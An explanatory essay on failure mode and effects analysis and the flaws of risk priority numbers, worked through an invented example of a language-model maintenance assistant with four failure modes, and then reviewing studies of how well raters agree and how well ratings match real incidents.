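# Ranking the failure modes of AI systems: risk priority numbers and the analytic network process

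## What failure mode analysis does, and the example used throughout

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a system could fail and deciding which to deal with first. For each part or function of the system, a team asks what could go wrong, what would cause it, what would follow, and what already guards against it. They write the answers in a table with one row for each failure mode. Usually they also give each row three ratings from 1 to 10, multiply these to get a risk priority number (RPN), and start work on the rows with the highest RPNs.

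A failure mode is a specific way in which a part, step or function fails to do what it should, as distinct from the reason it fails. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to the US military's version of the method, gives the example of a transistor whose silicon chip cracks, stopping current from passing between two of the transistor's terminals. The break in the circuit is the failure mode, because that is what someone testing the part would observe, and the crack is the mechanism that causes it.

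### Origins and spread

Most accounts date failure mode analysis to 1949, when the US military issued a procedure called MIL-P-1629. *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a reference page from the electrical engineers' association IEEE, gives that date. Barsalou (2024) gives it too in *75 Years of FMEAs*, but adds that other writers disagree about both the year and the inventor. The Reliability Analysis Center, for example, credited NASA. NASA was founded in 1958, so the military has the better claim, provided the 1949 document had roughly the same content as its successors. NASA's contractors were using versions of the method by the early 1960s.

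The best-known military version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-1629A. The department cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but some military and space projects still follow it.

Carmakers adopted the method next, though the date is again uncertain. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, says Ford brought it into the industry in the 1970s, while SAE, the engineering society that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, puts the start in the late 1960s. For a long time each company had its own forms. According to *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995), Chrysler, Ford and General Motors issued a joint manual in 1993, and an SAE standard soon replaced it. Barsalou notes that health care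 facilities and makers of medical products now use FMEA too.

### The worksheet

An analysis starts by describing what the system is for, what each part or function contributes, and what counts as failure. The Department of Defense offered two approaches for the next step. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists physical items from drawings. The functional approach starts from what each item is supposed to put out, and it suits systems whose parts nobody can yet list individually. It fits a language model better, because no drawing of the model shows which component is responsible for a particular sentence.

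The department supplied a checklist to help analysts find failure modes. Analysts check whether the item operates too early, fails to start on time, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output, or delivers degraded output. Most of these checks suit a valve or a radio. A language model's usual failure is a fluent but wrong answer, which falls under degraded output or the catch-all entry for "other unique failure conditions".

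The worksheet's layout varies between organisations. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reproduces a textbook worksheet for a car's cooling fan, and one of its rows shows what goes in each column.

| Column | What the team writes there | Entry for the cooling fan |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the item should do | Motor gives mechanical power to the fans |
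| Failure mode | How it fails to do that | Fan vibrates |
| Effect | What follows | Audible noise and vibration; more wear on the motor |
| Cause | Why it happens | Fan's centre of gravity lies off its axis of rotation |
| Control | What already prevents or reveals it | Lightweight fan design; vibration tests on vehicles |
| Ratings | Severity, occurrence, detection | 5, 5, 4 |

Many worksheets add a column for the action the team decides on and who will carry it out. The team fills in this column after ranking the rows.

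Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on its place in the causal chain. The Department of Defense built this into its procedure by asking for the effects of every failure on the item itself, on the next level up, and on the system as a whole. A module's failed output then becomes a failure mode in the analysis of the larger assembly. So FMEA does trace consequences from one item to another, moving upwards from the part to the whole.

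### Three ratings and their product

Severity is how bad the effect is, and by convention the team rates the worst effect that could plausibly follow. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how hard the failure is to catch in time. On all three scales 10 is worst, so a high detection rating means the team will probably *not* detect the failure.

Teams assign the numbers using tables of descriptions. The tables below condense the scales that Franceschini and Galetto take from the same textbook as the fan example.

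| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | Failure unlikely, none on record | Proven methods available at the concept stage |
| 5 | Moderate effect, some dissatisfaction | Occasional failures | Tests on preproduction components |
| 7 | Performance badly affected, still safe | Moderately high number of failures | Tests on prototypes with the components installed |
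| 9 | Potentially hazardous | Very high number of failures | Only unproven or unreliable techniques |
| 10 | Hazardous, sudden failure | Failure almost certain | No known technique |

The detection column here is meant for designing a physical product, where the concern is how late in development a weakness is found. For a process that is already running, a team instead rates its everyday checks, such as inspections and random samples. An AI system in daily use is closer to a running process.

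The risk priority number is then

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection,

and it runs from 1 to 1,000. It comes from the carmakers' branch of the method; *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* describes it as an integral part of the automobile version, and also as "seriously flawed". The Department of Defense had no such product. It sorted failures into four classes of severity, from catastrophic (a death, or the loss of an aircraft, tank or ship) down to minor, and ranked them by severity and probability together.

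For the vibrating fan, the RPN is 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. The worksheet has three more rows. A motor mounted at the wrong angle, an easy mistake because its screw holes are symmetrically spaced, gets 6 × 6 × 3 = 108. Motor burnout gets 5 × 2 × 5 = 50, and a motor sitting off-centre in its housing gets 7 × 2 × 3 = 42. The team would therefore look at the screw holes first and the off-centre motor last, even though it has the highest severity of the four.

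An FMEA can have hundreds of rows. Barsalou describes teams as usually working down from the highest RPN until time or money runs out, so the ranking matters mostly because it determines which rows they reach before stopping. If two rows near the top change places, the team still fixes both, but a row that slips just below the stopping point may get no attention. The Reliability Analysis Center advised readers to treat the numbers in such rankings only as relative indicators, because people assign them subjectively.

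A ranking also has to come early enough to be useful. According to the foreword to the 1980 standard, the main criticism of the method had been that it did little to improve designs, mostly because engineers did the analysis too late and in isolation from the designers.

### One failure at a time

Failure mode analysis relies on a simplification. The Department of Defense instructed analysts to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system" while they traced its effects. Without a rule like this, analysts would have too many combinations to trace, since a list of 100 failure modes contains 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three.

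The department did allow exceptions. When a failure was undetectable, the analyst had to look for a second failure that would combine with it to produce a critical or catastrophic result. The analyst also had to list multiple failures with results that serious. When the item under study was a backup, the analyst had to assume that the failure requiring the backup had already happened. These sensible provisions bring the worst combinations onto the worksheet, but they give no general way to weigh a failure mode by its influence on all the others. The standard also excluded software, although engineers have since adapted FMEA to it.

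For AI systems the simplification is harder to defend. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action even though no component seems to have failed on its own. They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents as if the agents failed independently, since agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

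Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to such systems. Their table lists typical causes, warning signals and controls for twelve failure modes, including unsupported output, unsafe actions and continued reuse of stale memory. An engineer with a month to spend would learn a good deal from the table about what to look for, but it has no ratings, so the engineer would still have to work out where to begin.

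AI failures contribute to one another, but FMEA rates them one at a time. Can a team rank them in a way that accounts for these connections, and would that ranking be worth the extra work?

One candidate is the analytic network process (ANP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised for ranking items that influence one another, including in loops. People compare two items at a time, judging how many times more one matters than the other in a stated respect, and a calculation turns their judgements into weights.

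### The example: a maintenance assistant

The following system and its ratings are invented. The system resembles the assistant that Pan and colleagues describe, except that it also writes to the records it reads from.

A factory gives its technicians an assistant built on a language model. A technician asks how to replace the seal on a certain pump. The assistant searches a store of maintenance procedures and records of past jobs, then sends what it finds to the model. The model writes step-by-step instructions. A separate program, the automatic checker, compares the instructions with the retrieved text and either approves them or holds them back. Finally, the assistant files a work order, which records the job to be done, the machine and the parts needed.

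The team that runs the assistant has identified four failure modes. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure | Old revisions remain in the store | Technician follows outdated steps | Revision number appears beside the answer | 5 | 6 | 4 |
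| F2: the model gives an instruction no source supports | Retrieved text leaves a gap and the model fills it | Technician damages the machine or works unsafely | Automatic checker; technician's own knowledge | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| F3: the checker passes a wrong answer | Checker matches wording and misses errors of substance | Wrong answer reaches the technician | Occasional audit by hand | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| F4: the assistant files a wrong work order | Order names the wrong machine, part or task | Someone does the wrong job on equipment in use | Supervisor looks over new orders | 9 | 3 | 5 |

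Each rating is reasonable on its own. A superseded procedure is common in this factory but often still works, and an attentive technician can see the revision number. A wrong work order is rare, but it gets 9 for severity because it could send someone to open a pipe that is under pressure. The checker's failure gets only 4 for severity because it does harm only if there is a wrong answer to let through. It gets 9 for detection because almost nobody checks whether the checker is working.

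Now suppose revision 4 of the seal procedure has replaced revision 3, and the assistant retrieves revision 3 (F1). The old text does not cover the new type of seal, so the model makes up a tightening value (F2). The checker finds that nearly all the wording matches the retrieved page and passes the answer (F3). The assistant then files a work order that contains the invented value and cites revision 3 (F4). The supervisor misses the error, a technician does the job, and the order joins the records of past jobs.

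Those records are in the store that the assistant searches. The next time someone asks about that pump, the search turns up a recent, completed job that cites revision 3, which makes revision 3 more likely to come up again. F4 has raised the chance of F1, and the sequence can repeat with one more misleading record in the store.

The ratings in the table leave all of this out. F2's detection rating of 6 applies only when the checker works, and in F3 it doesn't. F1's occurrence rating of 6 is based on the store as it is today, before more wrong orders go into it. If the team kept wrong work orders out of the records, they would lower the occurrence of F1 as well as F4, but neither row has a place to record that gain.

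## Calculating risk priority numbers, and what multiplication does to the order

Multiplying the three ratings for each of the maintenance assistant's failure modes gives these RPNs.

| Failure mode | S × O × D | RPN |
|---|---|---|
| F2: the model gives an instruction no source supports | 7 × 5 × 6 | 210 |
| F3: the checker passes a wrong answer | 4 × 5 × 9 | 180 |
| F4: the assistant files a wrong work order | 9 × 3 × 5 | 135 |
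| F1: the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure | 5 × 6 × 4 | 120 |

A team working down this list would start with the model's unsupported instructions and then move to the checker. The wrong work order comes third, although it has the highest severity, so a team with time for only two rows would not address it.

That may be a sensible order. The trouble is that it depends heavily on how someone chose to number the rating scales.

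### Why the product has no fixed meaning

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by what people can do with their numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies his scheme to risk scores. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so differences can be compared, as with temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length does, and it is the only one of the three on which one thing can be twice another. A 20 cm rod is twice as long as a 10 cm rod, and the same holds in inches. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

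FMEA ratings are ordinal. A severity of 9 (potentially hazardous) is worse than a 7 (performance badly affected, still safe), which is worse than a 5 (moderate effect), but these descriptions don't imply that the two steps are equal or that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5. The statistician Donald Wheeler argues in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that multiplication needs a ratio scale and that these ratings don't even reach an interval scale. He concluded that using RPNs is "an exercise in absurdity".

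*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the principle behind Stevens's scheme: when two ways of assigning numbers are equally legitimate, analysts should use only statistics that don't change between them. To test the RPN against this principle, suppose the occurrence scale had skipped the number 6, so that its ten levels ran 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11. The descriptions and their order are the same, so the team would choose the same description for each failure mode. But F1's occurrence level is now numbered 7 instead of 6. Its RPN becomes 5 × 7 × 4 = 140, and it passes F4 at 135.

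Bigger changes to the numbering can put any of the four failure modes first. If F1's occurrence level becomes 11, and the levels above it move up to keep the order, F1 scores 220. The same change to F3's detection level gives F3 a score of 220. If F4's severity level becomes 15, F4 scores 225. This is possible because no failure mode is at least as bad as another on all three ratings, so the descriptions the team chose don't determine the order of any of the six pairs until the levels are numbered.

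Equal steps wouldn't be enough to make the product rank failure modes reliably either. If the occurrence scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every step would stay the same size, but F1 would score 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 and F4 would score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, which again reverses their order.

Some teams renumber their scales. One of Wheeler's clients replaced the ten levels with four and numbered them 1, 3, 6 and 9. A reader who commented on his article uses only 1, 3 and 9.

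Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme as a guide to what analysts may calculate. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, say that people who apply it today have not dealt with the early criticisms and ignore later developments in data analysis. The rule against multiplying ordinal numbers is therefore disputed, but F1 and F4 change places whether or not one accepts it. Anyone defending the RPN has to argue that the numbers 1 to 10 fit the facts better than the alternatives.

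That can be checked for occurrence, because some scales attach a rate to each level. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses one from radiotherapy. Its lowest level means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and its highest means more than 5%. The rates therefore differ by a factor of at least 500, while the ratings differ by a factor of 10. On the detection scale, the chance of missing a failure ranges from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5, a factor of at least 2,000.

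If the steps on that occurrence scale were even, each would roughly double the rate. F1, at level 6, would then happen about eight times as often as F4, at level 3, but its occurrence rating in the RPN is only twice as high. Mercolli and colleagues ask whether simply multiplying the ratings is meaningful, and on these figures it isn't meaningful for occurrence.

### Ties, gaps and jumps

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* lists three more problems: very different failure modes can have the same RPN, there are gaps between the possible values, and a small change in a rating doesn't always have the same effect.

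Rating three scales from 1 to 10 gives 1,000 possible combinations. Wheeler shows that these produce only 120 different RPNs, and some RPNs come from 24 different combinations. F1's RPN of 120 is one of these. Barsalou gives two other combinations that produce 120. One has severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, which describes a threat to life or limb with an excellent check in place. The other has severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, which describes a problem that customers would hardly notice but no check would catch.

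Wheeler gives a starker example of his own, in which two failures have the same RPN, 360, under the car industry's rating tables. One is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it during design. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that also occurs in about one vehicle in three, but engineers can't catch it during design.

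An RPN of 360 also ranks higher than it appears to. It exceeds the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 combinations, because most combinations have RPNs near the bottom of the range. In the example, F2's RPN of 210 exceeds those of 710 combinations, and even F1, last on the list with 120, exceeds 529. A manager who reads 120 out of 1,000 as 12% would therefore underestimate how high it ranks.

RPN values are sparser toward the top of the scale, where the highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes that many people wrongly believe any number in the range is possible. The gaps don't affect the ranking, but they mislead people who read meaning into the distances between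 values, since the drop from 1,000 to 900 is a change of one point on one rating.

The jumps in the RPN matter more. Ciani and colleagues observe that one extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 4 when both are 2. In the example, an extra point of severity adds 45 to F3 and only 15 to F4. Two careful people can easily differ by a point, and if the team had given F3 a severity of 5 instead of 4, it would have scored 225 and topped the list. Raising F4 from 9 to 10, the worst severity possible, would have left it third.

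The product also gives the three ratings equal weight, so swapping the severity and detection ratings doesn't change the RPN. A team might reasonably care more about how bad an outcome is than about how good its checks are, but the RPN can't reflect that preference. Krisper objects to including detection at all, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. That goes too far, because an inspector who catches a fault in time does prevent harm.

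### The case for keeping the number

Several practitioners replied to these criticisms in the comments under Wheeler's article. One wrote that the RPN helps engineers judge but doesn't replace their judgement, and that anything that endangers life gets attention however low its other ratings are. Another, whose customers in the car industry require FMEAs, sorts failure modes into three classes by severity (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and uses the RPN only within each class. In the example, this method ranks F4 first, followed by F2, F3 and F1.

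This deals with Wheeler's hazard and cosmetic flaw, but the order within a class, such as that of F2, F3 and F1, still depends on the numbering. The result also depends on where the team sets the cutoff. Franceschini and Galetto describe a policy of examining every failure mode with a severity above 9 or an RPN above 500. None of the assistant's four failure modes would qualify, including F4, which has a severity of 9.

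The manuals' publishers had conceded much of the criticism by 2008. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, publishes the joint manual for Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Its fourth edition, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), suggests that teams not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk, and advises against thresholds. SAE also played down thresholds in its standard. But Barsalou reports that some customers still make suppliers act on every RPN above a fixed value.

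Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful defence of the RPN in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, which covers proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment for cancer. They accept that the RPN is a poor way to rank single failure modes, but use it to compare ways of checking a patient's treatment plan. Experts rated 44 failure modes as if nobody checked the plan, then again under each of three checking methods. The total RPN fell by 40.3% when staff used the treatment machine's log files, by 34.7% when they measured the radiation dose, and by 8.5% when they recalculated the dose independently.

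Emert and colleagues say that for this to work, the raters must use the same scales throughout, and readers should look at broad patterns. That seems a fair use of a rough score, though renumbering the scales could still change the results. A different numbering could plausibly close the gap between 40.3% and 34.7%, but it would take a much stranger one to lift the recalculation method from 8.5% to the top. The maintenance team could use RPNs in this way to compare two possible upgrades to the assistant, but not to decide which of the four failure modes to work on first.

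### Ranking by severity first

Wheeler proposes writing the three ratings side by side as a code instead of multiplying them, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Sorting the codes from highest to lowest ranks failure modes by severity, then by occurrence when severity is equal, and by detection only when both are equal. In the example, the codes are 935 for F4, 756 for F2, 564 for F1 and 459 for F3.

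This severity-first ordering involves no arithmetic on the ratings, so renumbering the levels doesn't change it as long as they stay in the same order. Two failure modes tie only if all three of their ratings match. Wheeler recommends five levels per scale, which gives each of the 125 possible combinations its own code. Teams that prefer ten levels can number them 0 to 9 so that each rating stays a single digit.

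The drawback of this ordering is its rigidity. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. This ordering ranks 811, a severe failure that almost never happens and that someone is almost certain to catch, above 799, a slightly less severe failure that happens constantly and that nobody is likely to notice. Another reader compared a well-controlled job at 1,000 feet with a job at 10 feet that causes 60 incidents a month, and asked where a company should spend its money. A company following a severity-first list would spend it on the job at 1,000 feet.

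For the assistant, severity-first ordering moves F3, the checker's failure, from second place to last because its severity is only 4. There is often a wrong answer for the checker to let through, but this doesn't affect F3's place because severity has already decided it.

### The Action Priority tables

In 2019, AIAG and VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with tables. These assign each combination of ratings an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. AIAG's web page *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists the tables among the handbook's major changes. SAE International (2021) then added the method to its own standard.

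Barsalou explains that for a High grade, the team must either make improvements or document why the current controls are enough. For a Medium grade, it should do one or the other, and for a Low grade, it doesn't need to do either. The grades describe how urgently the team should act, which isn't quite the same as how large the risk is.

The team finds the band that each rating falls into and reads the grade from the cell where those bands meet. Barsalou condenses the tables into a single grid, which gives these results for the example.

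| Failure mode | Severity band | Occurrence band | Detection band | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4–6 | 6–7 | 2–4 | Medium |
| F2 | 7–8 | 4–5 | 5–6 | Medium |
| F3 | 4–6 | 4–5 | 7–10 | Medium |
| F4 | 9–10 | 2–3 | 5–6 | Medium |

All four failure modes are Medium, so the team knows to look at each of them but not where to begin. A one-point change in a rating can still move a failure mode near the edge of a band into the next one. F2 would become High with one more point for detection, and F4 would become High with one more point for occurrence. F1 would become Low with one point fewer for occurrence.

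The tables correct the equal weighting. Barsalou's two combinations both have the same RPN as F1, 120, but in the tables the threat to life is High and the barely noticeable problem is Low. The team also does no arithmetic, because it only looks up levels. But someone had to decide where each band ends and what goes in each cell, and those decisions are open to dispute. Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024) have proposed two alternative grids with the same number of bands for each rating.

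Barsalou tested whether the new grades would save work by generating 10,000 combinations of ratings. He found that 3,199 were High, while 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more. Teams that act only on Highs would therefore have fewer actions to take than before, but those that also act on Mediums would have about as many. The proportions are only a rough guide, because his combinations use every rating from 1 to 10 equally often and few real worksheets would.

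### Taking the lowest rating

Franceschini and Galetto wanted to treat the ratings as ordinal and still let a team decide how much each one matters. In the simplest version of their method, where all three matter equally, a failure mode's score is its lowest rating, so it ranks high only if all three ratings are high.

F2 scores 5, F1 and F3 score 4, and F4 scores 3. To break a tie, the team counts how many of each failure mode's ratings lie above the shared score. F1 has two (5 and 6), as does F3 (5 and 9), so they remain tied. F4 comes last because its severity of 9 can't offset its rarity.

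A team that finds this unacceptable can change the weights. It gives each factor an importance from 1 to 10 and subtracts that from 11 to get a floor. Any rating below its floor moves up to the floor, and the score is the lowest of the resulting numbers:

score = the minimum, over the three factors, of max(11 − importance, rating).

An unimportant factor has a high floor, so it rarely lowers the score. Suppose the team sets importance at 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection, which gives floors of 1, 6 and 10. F4's ratings of 9, 3 and 5 become 9, 6 and 10, so its score is 6. F2 also scores 6, F1 scores 5 and F3 scores 4. The tie-break doesn't separate F4 from F2, because each has one original rating above 6.

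Franceschini and Galetto applied the same weights to the car's cooling fan. The off-centre motor, which had ranked last by RPN, moved to first place.

The method gets rid of both the multiplication and the equal weights. It still compares ratings across scales, since finding the lowest rating means treating an occurrence of 3 as lower than a detection of 5. Franceschini and Galetto explicitly assume that the same level stands for the same degree of danger on every scale. If that is wrong, renumbering one scale can still change the order. Ties are also common because there are only ten possible scores.

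### Other formulas

Ciani and colleagues compare four formulas that, like the RPN, turn the three ratings into a single number.

The simplest alternative to multiplying the ratings is to add them. This is justified if each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, as when each occurrence level doubles the rate, because adding the ratings then amounts to multiplying the quantities. The international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, has included the sum since 2018 for ratings of this kind. However, the steps have to be the same size on all three scales, and it's hard to say what quantity a severity rating would stand for. The sum can take every whole value from 3 to 30, and raising any rating by one point always adds one to it. But many more combinations of ratings tie, with up to 75 sharing a value.

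An exponential version raises 3 to the power of each rating and adds the results. It produces 220 different values instead of 120, and at most six combinations of ratings share a value. Teams can also weight the ratings. But a single high rating outweighs the other two. F3 scores 20,007 and F4 scores 19,953, almost entirely because each has one rating of 9.

A third formula multiplies occurrence by detection and then by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of severity. At most four combinations share a value, and severity dominates the score. The scores run into the millions, which makes them hard to interpret. The fourth formula takes the logarithm of the RPN, which reduces the range to between 0 and 3 without changing the order.

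Ciani and colleagues tried these formulas on ten failure modes of a train's ventilation system, using ratings from three reliability experts. Every formula ranked an electrical fault in a blower first. The formulas disagreed on the lower ranks, and the sum gave three failure modes the same score. They concluded that no formula fixes every defect without making another worse, and that the ordinary RPN had given the most reasonable order. They based that judgment of the order on their own impression of the lists, because they had no record of later failures to compare the rankings with.

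Here is what each method does with the maintenance assistant. The row for Franceschini and Galetto gives all three factors equal importance.

| Method | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 120 | 210 | 180 | 135 | F2, F3, F4, F1 |
| Severity first | 564 | 756 | 459 | 935 | F4, F2, F1, F3 |
| Action Priority | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | All tied |
| Franceschini and Galetto | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | F2, then F1 and F3 tied, F4 |
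| Sum | 15 | 18 | 18 | 17 | F2 and F3 tied, then F4, F1 |
| Exponential | 1,053 | 3,159 | 20,007 | 19,953 | F3, F4, F2, F1 |
| Severity as a power | 3,562 | 32,899 | 2,457 | 121,546 | F4, F2, F1, F3 |
| Logarithm of the RPN | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.13 | F2, F3, F4, F1 |

The checker's failure, F3, ranks anywhere from first to last depending on the ordering method. If the team has to choose from this table, severity-first ordering is the most defensible, because it uses only the information in the ratings and anyone can see the value judgement behind it. The team should then closely examine any row with a low severity and high ratings elsewhere, in this case F3.

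None of these methods represents dependence between failure modes. They all use the same twelve ratings and treat each row separately, so the table would be the same whether or not wrong work orders went back into the store. To rank failure modes by their influence on one another, as the analytic network process does, the team would need information that the worksheet has no column for.

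## Whether teams agree on the ratings, and whether the ratings match real failures

The maintenance assistant's twelve ratings are one team's opinions. They might be unreliable, meaning that another team would rate the same system differently, or invalid, meaning that they don't match what later goes wrong. Reliable ratings can still be invalid. For example, ten engineers might agree on a rating because they all underestimate how often the checker fails. But if two teams rate the same system differently, at least one of them is wrong.

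### How far teams agree

Shebl, Franklin and Barber began an experiment in 2009 and followed it up in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). One group of staff at each of two English hospitals in the same NHS trust analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups divided the process into similar steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their severity ratings, detection ratings and RPNs also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have worked on different problems.

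An overlap of only 17 failures suggests that both groups missed many. If each group had drawn its 50 failures at random from one pool, that overlap would imply a pool of about 147 (50 × 50 ÷ 17), and the groups found only 83 between them. This estimate is rough and probably low, because people tend to think of the same obvious failures first.

People also disagree when they rate the same list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), members of a seven-person team separately rated 34 ways in which radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. For 17 of the 34, their ratings of severity, occurrence or detection were more than 5 points apart. Emert and colleagues cite a study in which RPNs from experienced assessors varied by a factor of ten. They add that people find it hard to separate occurrence from detection, because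 it isn't always clear when an error counts as caught in time.

Much smaller disagreements between two teams, of no more than one point on any rating, would reorder the maintenance assistant's failure modes.

| Failure mode | Lowest possible RPN | First team's RPN | Highest possible RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: superseded procedure | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| F2: unsupported instruction | 120 | 210 | 336 |
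| F3: checker passes a wrong answer | 96 | 180 | 300 |
| F4: wrong work order | 64 | 135 | 240 |

Any of the four failure modes could rank first or last. Ranking by severity first is more stable in this case because the severity ratings are further apart. F4 would always rank first or second, and F3 third or last.

Some differences between teams' ratings reflect real differences between their workplaces. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compares two hospitals that give the same kind of whole-body radiation treatment. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first at one hospital and 15th at the other, where the detection rating was almost three times lower. The second hospital checks the manual calculation twice and measures the dose on every patient, so its staff may well catch the error more often. However, the raters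 were supposed to disregard existing quality checks, and some may not have. Teams need to agree on which checks count before they rate detection.

Better agreement is possible. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) presents an FMEA for hospital discharge summaries written by a language model, with 14 failure modes and five-point scales. Reviewers independently marked up 36 summaries in two rounds. Agreement improved between the rounds, and by the end it was good on severity and detectability and moderate to substantial on which failures were present. The study didn't measure agreement on occurrence. The reviewers also had an easier task than most FMEA teams, because they were judging errors in an existing text instead of imagining errors that might happen. Still, the maintenance team could rate the severity of F2 in a similar way, by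 reading a sample of the assistant's unsupported instructions.

### Averaging or discussing

When raters disagree, the team has to combine their ratings into one number, and the method it uses affects the ranking. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested this with a hospital team that had identified 30 failure modes in giving chemotherapy. The members first rated the failure modes independently, and the researchers averaged their scores. The team also agreed on scores through discussion. The two methods gave different scores for almost three-fifths of the failure modes, and the gap was substantial for just over a third. Discussion put almost twice as many failure modes above the cutoff for action as averaging did.

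Ashley and Armitage favour discussion because it brings disagreements into the open, so the team can resolve them. That is a good reason for discussion, but it doesn't show that the agreed score is more accurate. Discussion can also leave no record of the disagreement. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists rated failure modes separately and the team then settled their differences, but nobody formally recorded how large the differences were. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, an analysis of equipment in a healthcare training centre, recommends having several people rate detection independently and reporting how well they agree. Teams would benefit from doing this for all three ratings and keeping the individual scores after the discussion.

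### Comparing ratings with what went wrong

Shebl and colleagues tested validity by comparing the two antibiotic analyses with three years of the hospitals' incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the groups had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither group had listed. The remaining two involved the wrong route for giving the drug.

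The ratings didn't match the reports well either. The groups expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported the incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The groups gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, but every reported incident had caused minor harm or none.

These mismatches are weaker evidence than the missing doses. Incident reports capture only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records, so the groups may have been closer to the true frequency than the reports were. Their severity ratings were also bound to look high, because FMEA teams usually rate the worst plausible effect, while an incident report describes what actually happened. But under-reporting can't explain why neither group thought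 of a failure that staff did report.

Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar gap. Their team had not foreseen 13 of 38 reported incidents. Nine of the 13 were delays or scheduling problems, which the team may not have thought of as treatment failures. Incident reports can fill some of these gaps. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic that linked its reporting system to its FMEA for more than 15 months and found 16 failure modes that the original analysis had missed.

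Dean (2003), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes and Effects*, compared experts' ratings of air compressor failures on US Navy ships with ratings derived from five years of historical data. Eight experts rated between 77 and 87 failure modes for each of four types of installation. They first rated alone, then saw the group's averages and discussed them until they agreed. Dean replaced the detection rating with a rating of how difficult the repair would be for the crew, so the study doesn't show whether experts can rate detection.

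The experts' severity and repair ratings broadly followed the historical ones, but their occurrence ratings did not. Dean suggests that the experts were influenced by recent failures and couldn't recall the whole five years. Errors in the occurrence ratings matter a great deal for the ranking because, in one set of 87 failure modes, occurrence multiplied by repair accounted for 89% of the variation in the experts' RPNs.

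Dean still concluded that the experts' RPNs were consistent with the history, but his main test was too easy. He checked only whether the experts' RPN was at least as high as the historical one, which was true of 60% to 82% of failure modes, depending on the installation. Experts who rated every failure mode 10 on every scale would have scored 100%. His more useful suggestion was to take the occurrence rating from the records and the other two from the experts.

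Records can sometimes supply detection as well. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, estimate both ratings when staff carry out the same check twice. Suppose a failure happens N times and each check has a chance c of catching it. The first check catches n₁ = N × c, and the second catches n₂ = (N − n₁) × c of those that remain. Solving these equations gives

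c = 1 − n₂/n₁ and N = n₁²/(n₁ − n₂).

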